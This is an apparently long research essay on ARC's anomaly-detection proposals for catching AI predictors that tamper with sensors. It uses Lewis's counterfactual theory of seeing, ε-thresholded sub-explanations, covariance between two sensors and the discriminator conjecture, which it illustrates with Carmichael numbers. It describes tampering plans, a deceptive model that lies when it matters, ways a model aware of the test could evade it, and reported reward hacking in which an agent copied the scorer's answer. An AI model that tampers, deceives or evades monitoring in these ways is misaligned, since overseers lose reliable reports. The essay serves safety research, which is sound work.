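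One of Lewis's examples shows how much variety the test requires. A blind man wears a light meter connected to electrodes that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever the scene is bright enough. By chance, that landscape is in front of him. His experience depends partly on the scene, but any equally bright scene would have produced the same one, so Lewis denies that he sees. In the vault, a pressure plate that plays a stored picture of a diamond whenever it detects the right weight would be similar. The picture would disappear if someone emptied the pedestal, but not if someone replaced the diamond with a fake of the same weight.

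The dependence need not be perfect. A laser beam in the scene might blind someone instantly, but that person can still see when there is no laser. Lewis also imagines being hypnotized so that every Martian looks to him like a black cat. He still sees perfectly well when no Martians are around. The test leaves some cases undecided because the size of the class, the number of groups and the closeness of the match all vary by degree.

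In Lewis's hardest case, his eye works normally and gives him an accurate experience of the scene, but a censor stands ready to give him exactly that experience whatever the scene is. The censor does nothing, because the actual scene already causes that experience. Lewis concludes that he does not see, because a different scene would have made no difference to his experience.

Lewis counts the censor, despite the objection that it never acts, because its idleness is part of how the experience comes about. If the scene were different, the censor would act, so we can't imagine a different scene while keeping the censor idle. We also can't ignore every absence of interference, because ordinary processes may contain many of them. In some electronic circuits, for example, a gate gives a signal only if one of its two inputs is on and the other is off.

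Two years later, Lewis published a reply under the pseudonym Bruce Le Catt. In *Censored Vision*, Le Catt (1982) argues that the person does see, because each step from scene to experience depends on the one before, even though the experience does not depend on the scene overall. A different scene would have caused a different signal partway along the optic nerve. If that signal had been different after the censor had checked the scene and found nothing to do, the experience would have been different too. Le Catt assumes that the censor is separate from the mechanism of sight. If it is part of that mechanism, neither his rule nor intuition clearly settles whether the person sees.

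### A tamperer who stands ready

Suppose a tamperer watches the pedestal with a recording ready to start before the next frame if the diamond disappears. On a night when nobody takes the diamond, the tamperer does nothing, and the picture comes from the real diamond through the working camera.

Lewis's test counts this as a bad reading, because the screen would show a diamond whether or not there was one in the vault. Le Catt's rule counts it as a good one, because the camera's signal depends on the diamond and, with the tamperer idle, the screen depends on the camera's signal. ARC's definition seems to count it as good too, since light from a stable arrangement of atoms produced the picture. But this depends on whether the normal reason is worded as "nobody interfered", which is still true tonight, or "nobody would have interfered", which is false.

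I think the two verdicts are answers to different questions. Nobody has tampered with tonight's reading, but the picture is still not worth watching, because it would look the same after a theft. A detector that raises the alarm only when the recording starts may also be too late to save the diamond.

Roger and colleagues at Redwood leave comparable cases out of their benchmark's validation data. In these cases, the diamond is there and all the measurements are positive, but at least one would have been positive without the diamond. This criterion is close to Lewis's test with a single alternative, the diamond's absence. In one of their simulated vaults, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and changes the code that reports the vault's shine and contents. When the robber takes the diamond, all three measurements stay positive. If the robber had left the diamond, the same changes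 would have produced one of the excluded cases.

A diamond detector would accept these cases and a tampering detector would reject them. The benchmark leaves them out of its scores because developers can use either kind of detector to remove the incentive to tamper. The scores therefore don't show which kind a detector is. The cases remain in the training data and make up half of the examples generated.

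METR found that in many runs of one programming task, the agent wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming that they were available. These attempts could not have succeeded. METR counted them as reward hacking, partly because training might have taught the model to make them, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were really cheating. If such an agent then solved the problem properly, its good score would still have the normal explanation.

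### Parts, paths or dependence

Counting shared parts is the worst way to decide whether two explanations are the same. The deceptive model shares every part with the honest one, and the copied answer leaves the whole checker in place, but a new camera or an artificial eye may share almost nothing with what it replaces. Any overlap threshold low enough to accept the new camera would therefore also accept the deceptive model.

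Comparing causal paths works better because it includes where the signal came from. It flags the loop, the fake and the copied answer, but not the idle tamperer if we look only at what actually happened. However, it also flags the repair unless we describe the path so broadly that the description covers both cameras, and Lewis's complaint about the "standard process" applies to that description too.

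*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* defends a version of the path view in which perception requires the scene to produce the experience, and an absence cannot produce anything. On that view, the tamperer's idleness did not help produce the picture. But many useful readings consist of absences. A burglar alarm that stays silent all night is good evidence that nobody broke in, even though the silence comes from something that did not happen.

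Dependence gives the best results in these cases, provided that we vary the outcome the owner cares about. After a swap, moving the real diamond makes no difference to the picture, so the fake and the replica both fail. The replica still fails the following night, when its atoms are as stable as any diamond's. The jeweller who returns the original causes no alarm. A repaired camera and rested inspectors pass because their readings still follow the outcome. For the copied answer, we vary whether the agent's program can do the task. According to its comments, o3's program contained a real kernel to use if it could not find the scorer's answer. If we broke that kernel, the comparison would still succeed, so the copied answer fails.

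The deceptive model is a harder case. In training, its answers follow the facts in nearly all circumstances, so it resembles Lewis under hypnosis, who sees well as long as no Martians appear. But the exception may be the night of the theft, which should matter more to an owner than thousands of nights on which the diamond is turned a little to the left. If we count that night among the alternatives, even the model's honest answers fail Lewis's test, and the trusted set contains readings that would have been good whatever had happened to the diamond.

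Testing for dependence also requires the owner to specify the outcome. The owner of a real vault can take the diamond out and watch the screen. With a predictor, someone has to construct an input in which the diamond is gone and everything else is unchanged, which is difficult if nobody can tell from the input whether the diamond is there. ARC turned to explanations to avoid finding the diamond inside the predictor, but a direct test of dependence brings that problem back.

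## Counting explanations by leaving parts out

ARC's own test leaves parts out of an explanation and checks how much the remaining parts still explain, without requiring anyone to find the diamond inside the predictor. If the remaining parts explain almost all the good readings on the trusted set but not tonight's, the test flags tonight's reading because it depends on something the trusted readings hardly depend on.

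### The test and ε

ARC set out the procedure in an appendix to its 2022 proposal:

1. Find an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of those forecasts that could be due to tampering or other bad reasons.
3. Consider the sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignores the rest. Call a sub-explanation plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted set.
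4. For a new input with a good forecast, look for the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least of it. If some plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for the forecast, flag the input.

The second step is needed because a thorough explanation of the trusted set may list tampering among the ways to get a good reading, even if the set contains none. A process that produced no tampering in a million cases may still have had a small chance of producing some. The owner doesn't have to know which of the listed mechanisms are bad. If the bad ones together account for less than ε, the sub-explanation made up of all the good mechanisms is plausibly good. It doesn't explain a tampered reading, so the test flags that reading.

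In the simplest case, there are N reasons for a good reading and no two of them operate at once. They occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Here is a made-up vault with five reasons and ε = 0.001.

| Reason for the good reading | Share of good readings | Can we leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.9400 | No |
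| A locked door stops a robber | 0.0580 | No |
| The system traps a robber | 0.0015 | No |
| Somebody loops the camera feed | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Somebody leaves a fake | 0.0001 | Yes |

We can leave out the loop and the fake together, because they account for only 0.0005 of the good readings. Leaving out any of the other three would exclude more than 0.001 of the good readings. When reasons don't overlap, as here, the search reduces to one comparison, and the test flags a reading if its reason accounts for at most ε of the good readings.

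The choice of ε therefore matters. If the owner raises it to 0.002 out of caution, we can also leave out the trap, and an honest defence sets off the alarm. If the owner lowers it to 0.0003, we can no longer leave out the loop, and a looped feed passes.

Reasons in a real network overlap and interact, so their shares can't just be added together. ARC wants to use a heuristic estimator to measure how much a sub-explanation explains. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how the estimator should respond to arguments. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that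 the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate is exactly 78.

Leaving out an argument reverses one of these steps. Without the proof about √101, the estimate for that digit goes back to 4.5, not to zero, as if nobody had worked it out. Likewise, when we leave a mechanism out of an explanation, we go back to the default guess about its effects.

### Two sensors that agree

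A mechanism that never occurred in the trusted cases has a share of zero, so we can always leave it out. The test therefore flags new kinds of tampering, as we want, but it also flags every new kind of honest defence. ARC's remedy is to explain why two sensors agree. The diamond may then be safe for any reason, as long as it shows up on both sensors for the normal reason.

Xu gave Filan a version with numbers. One sensor is a camera and the other weighs whatever is on the pedestal. During training a diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on in 25 per cent of cases. In fact both are on in 50 per cent, because the same diamond turns on both. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, makes up the difference:

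both on = 0.5 × 0.5 + covariance = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

The diamond's presence is a yes-or-no quantity that is "yes" half the time, so its variance is also 0.25. The diamond therefore accounts for the whole gap.

Noise can also trip the sensors. If it trips each one in one case in 1,000, independently of the other, it trips both in about one case in a million. Xu suggests that an adequate explanation should cover 99.9 per cent of the variation in training, so we can leave out joint noise with almost no loss of coverage. But if somebody tampers with both sensors tonight, they agree only because of two simultaneous disturbances. Xu takes this sort of mismatch as the warning sign, where the omitted part accounts for at most a thousandth of the variation on average but for all of the agreement in the case at hand.

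ARC adds a constraint so that honest defences pass the test. The sub-explanation must still explain nearly all the agreement in the trusted set, but must also explain why the camera is on tonight and, separately, why the plate is on tonight. The test then looks for a sub-explanation that meets these conditions without explaining why both are on together.

Filan thought he had misheard this, since it sounded like asking for the camera to be on and the plate to be on but not both. Xu agreed that it sounds absurd, but answered that an argument of this kind need not include every obvious deduction. This is less strange for averages. Knowing that two sensors are each on half the time does not tell us how often they are on together, so that fact has to come from a separate link in the explanation, and we can leave that link out. It is less clear what leaving it out means for a single night when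 both sensors are plainly on. Xu acknowledged that it makes little sense to call two sensors correlated on one data point, so he spoke instead of the statement "both are on". ARC thought the approach looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set it aside until the details of explanation and attribution were clearer.

### The five levers

Xu illustrates the whole procedure with a robber nobody saw in training and a predictor that takes the positions of five levers as input. Flipping the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth turns on the other. Each lever costs $1 to flip, so faking both readings costs $2 while protecting the diamond costs $3. A search for the cheapest lever positions that produce a good forecast will therefore find the fake.

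| Levers flipped | Cost | Why each sensor is on | Can we leave their agreement unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall keeps the diamond in place | No |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Each lever trips one sensor | Yes |
| All five | $5 | The diamond is there, and the levers trip both sensors | Yes |

No trusted case contains a wall, so the plain version of the test would leave the wall out and sound the alarm. Under the new constraint we have to keep it, because without it we cannot explain why the camera shows a diamond tonight or why the plate registers the diamond's weight. Once we keep the wall, the explanation has a diamond on the pedestal. We also have to keep the link from the diamond to the agreement of the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement in training. Both sensors are therefore on together, and the plan passes.

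With levers 4 and 5, we keep the link from each lever to its sensor, which explains each reading separately. We have no reason from the trusted cases to keep a link from the two levers to the agreement between the readings, so we leave it out. The agreement then has no explanation, and the test flags the plan.

Xu said it doesn't really matter if a plan that builds the wall also flips the last two levers, since the diamond is safe anyway. The test seems to be stricter. If levers 4 and 5 explain the two readings, we don't need the wall to explain either of them. We can leave out the wall and the joint effect of the levers, and the agreement is again unexplained. So the test would flag a plan that protects the diamond if its readings would have shown a diamond even with the diamond gone. An owner might welcome the warning, because the readings would be useless if the wall failed. But the procedure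 would then detect readings that don't depend on the diamond, as well as missing diamonds.

A plan that builds the wall and flips only lever 4 would pass. Lever 4 explains the camera, but we still need the wall to explain the plate.

### A billion reasons, or a thousand pieces of one

Everything so far depends on which sub-explanations we allow. ARC says that choosing one should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can call arbitrary cases good or bad. Otherwise, with a million trusted nights, we could pick any one night and write a sub-explanation that covers every night except those exactly like it. This sub-explanation would lose only about a millionth of the effect, so it would count as plausibly good, and the test would flag the night we picked. Since we could do this for any night, the test would flag them all. We must therefore keep or drop a mechanism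 such as "light from the diamond reaches the lens" for all nights at once.

Picking whole terms does not help if the terms are very small. ARC's predictor, for example, has a billion equally important heuristics for expecting objects to stay put. If ε is one in a billion, we can leave out any one of them as easily as we can leave out tampering.

ARC suggests two ways around this. One is to make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set because ε has to stay above the share of bad reasons. The other is to have the AI choose plans so that the reasons for good readings occur about as often as they normally do. Each heuristic would then come up about once in a billion plans, and tampering would be no more common than it was in training.

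ARC describes false alarms of this kind as quantitatively mild and extremely manageable. That is fair when the rare honest reasons are still rare in total. If reasons don't overlap, the rate of false alarms on familiar cases equals the combined share of the honest reasons whose individual shares are at most ε. That total is zero in the table of five reasons, but 100 per cent in the example with a billion heuristics, because every good reading there has a reason that we can leave out.

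The number of reasons is also partly up to whoever writes the explanation. Let the normal reason, that light from the diamond reaches the camera, account for 0.9 of the good readings, with ε = 0.001. Written as one item, we cannot leave it out, because only 0.1 of the effect would remain. Now divide it into 1,000 equal pieces according to the angle at which the diamond lies:

share of each piece = 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.0009

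share left without one piece = 1 − 0.0009 = 0.9991

The sub-explanation needs only 0.999, so we can leave out any one piece. If the diamond lies at the 412th angle tonight, we leave out the 412th piece and the test flags the night. The same goes for the other 999 angles. The test now flags 90 per cent of good readings, although nothing in the vault or the predictor has changed. Any division into 900 or more equal pieces would have the same effect.

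Merging items causes the opposite mistake. The single item "a diamond-shaped signal reaches the screen" covers both the live picture and the looped feed. We have to keep it to explain the trusted readings, but then it also explains the loop. The earlier claim that the test catches tampering therefore holds only if the explanation lists good and bad mechanisms separately.

So the test's count depends on how the explanation has already been divided into parts, and the test does not supply that division. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies the same gap in the available tools. Researchers who want to flag abnormal reasons need to be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism in a network. The common method, sparse dictionary learning, breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It identifies the active features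 but not the mechanisms, which the network's weights implement.

Xu doubted that a clean list of mechanisms exists. He told Filan that nobody would be able to say that a program behaves as it does because of seven distinct mechanisms. He expected a layered mess in which one thing splits into two and then interacts with a third. A heuristic argument would have to record both the mechanisms and how they relate.

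Perhaps a good argument would already have its own parts. Filan described a ball that rolls without friction down a ramp of height h. Its speed at the bottom is √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, whether the ramp is straight or has loops. A single argument from the conservation of energy covers all these ramps. It does not cover a ball that somebody places at the bottom and gives the same speed by hand. If the angle of the diamond is like the shape of the ramp, then a list of 1,000 angles is a clumsy way to write one argument.

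This is the most promising answer to the partition problem, but it needs a rule for when to stop generalising. A preference for short, general arguments would also favour "a diamond-shaped signal reaches the screen", which covers both a real diamond and a faked image. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* requires an explanation specific enough to separate a model that expects a person in front of the camera from one that expects somebody to doctor the picture. That requirement rules out the merged explanation, but only by specifying the distinction that the owner wants the test to find.

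The mathematics behind ARC's estimators doesn't determine how to divide an explanation into parts either. Christiano wrote in the comments on ARC's proposal that work with covariances and similar quantities had given him a clearer idea of how to credit an effect to one part of an argument. But a covariance can also be divided. If we write X as X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀₀, then Cov(X, Y) becomes a sum of 1,000 covariances, and we may be able to leave out each of them. In the same comments, Christiano listed limiting the number of sub-explanations among several problems that could each defeat the approach.

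### Intention as a common cause

The two-sensor version assumes that tampering reaches the sensors by separate routes. Filan objects that a capable AI's intention could cause both readings.

Xu replied that the action still has to manipulate one sensor and then the other, and that in training we could assume such manipulations never coincide. Filan suggested that perhaps we rule out the intention because it wasn't needed to explain the trusted cases, which leaves two disturbances that look like a coincidence. Xu agreed about the coincidence but admitted that there is a compelling sense in which "the AI wanted it, therefore it happened" is a valid argument.

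The test may survive even if we accept that argument of Filan's. If the system always aims at good readings, and gets them in the trusted cases by guarding the diamond, then the agreement of the sensors in training has two complete explanations, one through the diamond and one through the intention. Either is enough to explain the trusted cases. For a tampered night, we can keep the link from the diamond to the agreement and leave out the link from the intention. The trusted cases are still explained but the tampered night is not, so the test raises the alarm. For an honest night, the agreement becomes unexplained only if we leave out both links, and then we can't explain the trusted cases either. The objection therefore succeeds only if the explanation contains the intention and has no separate link for the diamond.

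This defence can cause false alarms. Suppose the owner has switched the system off on a quiet night, the diamond is in place and both sensors are on. We could keep the link from the intention, which explains every trusted case, and leave out the link from the diamond to the agreement. The resulting explanation is adequate for the trusted cases but does not cover this night, so the test would flag the night even though it is honest.

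A fake that looks and weighs like a diamond is also a common cause of both readings, and here too, whether we catch it depends on the list of parts. If the explanation lists the diamond and the fake separately, we can catch the fake by keeping its links to each sensor and leaving out its link to the sensors' agreement. If it has a single entry for "an object that looks and weighs like a diamond", we miss the fake.

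### A model that always considers betrayal

Vikrant Varma raised a different problem in the comments on ARC's proposal. Deceptive reasoning might already help produce a model's outputs during training, for example because the training data includes ARC's post about anomaly detection. A full explanation of the trusted cases would then include that reasoning, so the same explanation would seem to apply when the model later acts against its users.

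Christiano wasn't sure he fully understood the example, but he thought the test could handle it. Suppose the model decides each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its users, and always chooses the truth on the trusted set. A good explanation has to include this decision, because an explanation that left the outcome open would not match the model's behaviour. But we can replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain all the variation in the trusted outputs. On the night when the model lies about the diamond, the version with the constant does not explain why the model said the diamond would stay in the vault, so the test flags the output. Replacing the decision with a constant also lets the test flag the day-50 model.

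The decision only has to be nearly constant. If the model lied in one trusted case in 10,000, fixing its decision at "tell the truth" would lose roughly 0.0001 of the effect, which is within an ε of 0.001. If it lied in two cases in 1,000, the loss would be about 0.002, more than ε, and the fixed version would no longer be plausibly good. The owner could raise ε to 0.003, but would then get a false alarm from every honest mechanism with a share of up to 0.003.

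A model that had read about the test could also avoid detection without lying during training, by using the same deliberation to choose between two truthful ways of wording each answer. The deliberation would then account for a lot of harmless variation, so we could not replace all of it with a constant. Christiano's answer still works if the partition separates the decision to be truthful from the choice of words, because we could then fix the decision and let the wording vary.

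### What researchers can formalize so far

The Alignment Research Center's plan had three steps: define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a given case is due to a given explanation. The test with ε belongs to the third step. Christiano expected the first and third steps to be possible. He thought finding explanations was the most likely technical risk, because he had no simple story about why it should be feasible.

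He hoped that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. If the explanation has no more parameters than the model, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, might learn both in parallel. The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than the model. The game's rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, while a regularity on the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. But the pattern affects the grid only if it turns up by chance reasonably often, so a search as large as the simulation should find it.

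The formal definition has turned out to be hard as well. A heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, according to Christiano and colleagues in their 2024 paper. In the example of the square roots, the best guess about what the estimate will be after the first proof should be the present estimate, 90. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, the requirement is

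G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A program could meet this requirement by treating expressions of that form as a special case, without estimating anything well. The paper therefore also considers estimators whose errors average to zero over a known collection of problems. For products of normally distributed variables, it proves that computing a simple linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It finds approximate versions that a computer can calculate efficiently, but only under extra assumptions.

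In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The estimates have to be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no settled definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate cannot assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Michael Winer's overview of ARC's work gives an example from number theory. We want the average, over the first 2³⁰ whole numbers, of a quantity that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. If we check 1,000 numbers at random and their values add up to 40, a sampler estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another, so the 1,000 values give no information about the rest, and it estimates 40/2³⁰,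 which is almost zero. By the same standard, observing a million honest answers does not justify predicting that the next will be honest without an account of what produces them.

The best results so far concern networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any examples through the network. Including higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution, makes the method more accurate. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, it reaches a given small error faster than sampling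 by a factor proportional to the network's width.

The advantage also appears at practical sizes. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many samples would miss such an event about 99 times in 100. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, earlier methods that use a network's internals had also beaten naive sampling, before the team moved on to random networks.

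In these calculations, as in the two-sensor test, the variance of one quantity produces a covariance between two others. But a network with random weights has not learned to guard anything and has no normal reason for its outputs. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks before training. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as partly random and partly structured, and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

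Christiano described the current plan in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had earlier imagined accepting some facts about a model without explanation, such as the fact that a chess program treats a queen as worth nine pawns. That was worrying because ARC might then accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation too. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept unexplained regularities only in data from outside it. The estimator also has a computing budget m and is written G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate and π is the explanation. Christiano hopes that training a network with a trillion parameters would also build up a single explanation of about the same size. The estimator would work out unimportant details by computing for longer, so π would not have to list them.

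This would remove one source of arbitrariness, since nobody would choose which facts about the model to explain. It is also further from the 2022 test, which started from one regularity, the safe-looking diamond. To apply that test to π, researchers would have to divide a trillion-parameter explanation into parts and work out how much each part contributes to the good forecasts. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of finding good explanations by gradient descent below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

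## Counting explanations by whether a fast test can tell them apart

Leaving parts out of an explanation works only if someone has already divided it into parts. Christiano has suggested another way to find the divisions, which is to ask whether an efficient procedure, called a discriminator, could tell which of two mechanisms produced the effect on a given input.

The simplest case is a logic circuit C that outputs 1 whenever one of two unrelated smaller circuits, A or B, outputs 1. Intuitively, C has two mechanisms for outputting 1, and we can tell which one operated by running A and B separately. In a comment on ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano wrote that in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was an efficient way to tell them apart. He conjectured that this is always true and asked for counterexamples.

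He also phrased the conjecture as a question about arguments. Suppose a heuristic argument shows that C often outputs 1, and the argument treats cases A and B separately. Is there a general way either to find an efficient discriminator between A and B, or to find a better argument that unites them and shows that they were never separate mechanisms? If there is, we can count A and B as two explanations when it finds a discriminator and as one when it finds a uniting argument.

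The vault's owner could use a discriminator between honest and tampered forecasts as the detector. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that an AI able to predict the consequences of good and bad actions in detail can also tell those actions apart. If it can't, the problem is worse than the one ARC began with, because developers could not train a reporter to say whether the diamond was safe even if they had perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated cases.

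### Primes and Carmichael numbers

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano takes his hardest test case from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a whole number n is prime. We pick a random number a smaller than n, divide aⁿ by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when n has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail after one or two choices of a, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

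The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a theorem of Fermat's. If p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that does not divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore by their product, 561.

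A number n passes for every a if no prime divides n twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. When n is prime, the only such p is n itself, so the condition holds automatically. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Suppose we ask a computer for a prime whose digits add to 12, and it uses the Fermat test as its definition of "prime". No such prime exists, because any number whose digits add to 12 is a multiple of 3. If the computer works upwards and tries every a, it returns 561. The vault has the same problem if honest plans that meet the owner's demands are rare and tampering plans are common.

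The Miller–Rabin test catches 561 by looking at square roots of 1. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime n must divide one of those two factors, so x can only be 1 or n − 1, up to multiples of n. Since 560 = 16 × 35, we can start from 2³⁵ and square four times:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder when divided by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

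The remainder just before the first 1 is 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560. We can also find the factors 33 and 17 from 67, because 66 is a multiple of 33 and 68 is a multiple of 17. For the prime 13, the same procedure gives 8, 12 and 1, and 12 is one of the two roots a prime can have.

A second test raises a + X to the power n, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, it divides all the middle coefficients. In (1 + X)⁵ they are 5, 10, 10 and 5, but in (1 + X)⁴ they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. A randomized version of this test is also fast. A fast test can therefore tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so they are not a counterexample to the conjecture.

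Christiano worries about how easily we could have been in a world where training finds the Fermat test but nobody has a way to learn a stronger one. In some sense, a predictor with the same limitation couldn't tell whether the diamond was safe, so it couldn't answer honestly.

### Gliders, matrices and scrambled circuits

The other examples are easier. In one, a random 1,000 × 1,000 square of cells starts in the middle of a much larger Game of Life grid, and the output is 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge ever comes alive. Usually a glider reaches that edge, but very occasionally a larger travelling pattern does, and anyone who looks at the grid can see which.

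Another example uses the determinant of a matrix, a number computed by adding and subtracting products of its entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. The rows (2, 3) and (0, 0) give zero because every product contains a zero. The rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) give zero because the two products, both 12, happen to cancel. To tell these cases apart, we replace the non-zero entries with random numbers and recompute the determinant. The first matrix still gives zero, but the second almost certainly doesn't. With (5, 1) and (2, 7), for example, it gives 33. ARC's version uses large matrices that are mostly zeros, where such cancellations are extremely rare.

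The third example is a scrambled version of "A or B", in which nobody can see the two parts. A discriminator still exists, because one could unscramble the circuit and run A and B. Finding it from the scrambled circuit is hard, but Christiano doesn't count this as a counterexample, since the conjecture is only that a discriminator exists. He was also interested in a stronger version, in which the discriminator takes roughly as many bits to specify as the circuit. The scrambled circuit satisfies that too, because it has to contain the secret key used to scramble it.

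### Existing and being findable

Joe Benton pointed out that the conjecture has two readings. The first is that every model with distinct mechanisms has a discriminator, an efficient algorithm that identifies which mechanism produced a given output. The second is that an efficient algorithm can construct this discriminator from the model. The owner needs the second to be true, because the predictor does not come with a discriminator.

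For primes, only the weaker reading clearly holds. Miller–Rabin exists, but mathematicians found it by thinking about numbers, not by applying a general recipe to the Fermat test. Christiano notes that people had the Fermat test for many years without a robust one. A mechanical way to strengthen the Fermat test would have revealed something about primes that nobody knew until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

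He would be encouraged by a description of the stronger test that points to parts of the Fermat test and adds an instruction to randomize them, if that description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself. A search that could find the Fermat test should then be able to find the stronger one about as quickly, although gradient descent might still find one more easily than the other. No such description is known, but he thinks one is plausible for the test with the unknown X.

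Scrambling rules out the stronger reading if we take it literally. ARC's recent overview explains that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code can learn more than its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled in this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the training process instead and recording each piece of structure as it appears. This may work for the same reason that the scrambled circuit does not refute the conjecture, which is that whoever watched the scrambling could have kept the key. It does not help an owner who receives a finished model from somebody else.

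In practice, a detector may not need to work on every possible model. Keenan and colleagues' method starts from a model and its trusted samples, and can distinguish several abnormal mechanisms inside that model. This is a less demanding version of what the second reading requires.

### Christiano's doubts

Christiano estimated about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. His estimate was low partly because the claim would cover all circuits, with consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he had never seen anything much like it. Another reason was the difficulty of finding stronger tests automatically.

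The conjecture has some intuitive support, since it seems odd that a hidden structure could affect what a circuit does without leaving anything to detect. But the examples weaken this intuition. The result of the Fermat test depends on the factors of n, though the test doesn't compute them. A determinant can show that the non-zero entries of a matrix contain a certain pattern without showing where the pattern is. In both cases a discriminator turned out to exist, but the original computation didn't supply it.

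The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because nobody has said precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. A critic who wants to offer a counterexample first has to spend a long time on vague philosophy, and even then a defender can reply that the two mechanisms weren't really distinct.

If the conjecture fails for tampering, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. Developers also could not train an honest reporter. Researchers using interpretability might understand a predictor in every other respect and still be unable to tell which of its forecasts came from tampering.

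Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge harder questions, would also struggle if the best plans came from such a predictor. According to the Alignment Research Center, these methods might fail by producing less capable systems instead of systems that tamper. That would be safer, but developers might abandon the methods for more competitive ones. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, could still work if people and their assistants could harden the sensors. Christiano allows that the problem might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with systems well beyond human ability.

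### Measuring whether an argument unites two cases

The other half of Christiano's question is about better arguments, so it needs a measure of how good an argument is. Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed one in 2024, called surprise accounting. It adds up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

The terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first term counts how often the explanation "just works out" for no apparent reason, so a long list of special cases scores badly on it. The second counts whatever the explanation leaves to chance, which is a lot if the explanation is an empty remark.

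Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates placed apparently at random, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each row of the table adds one observation to the row above.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
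| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
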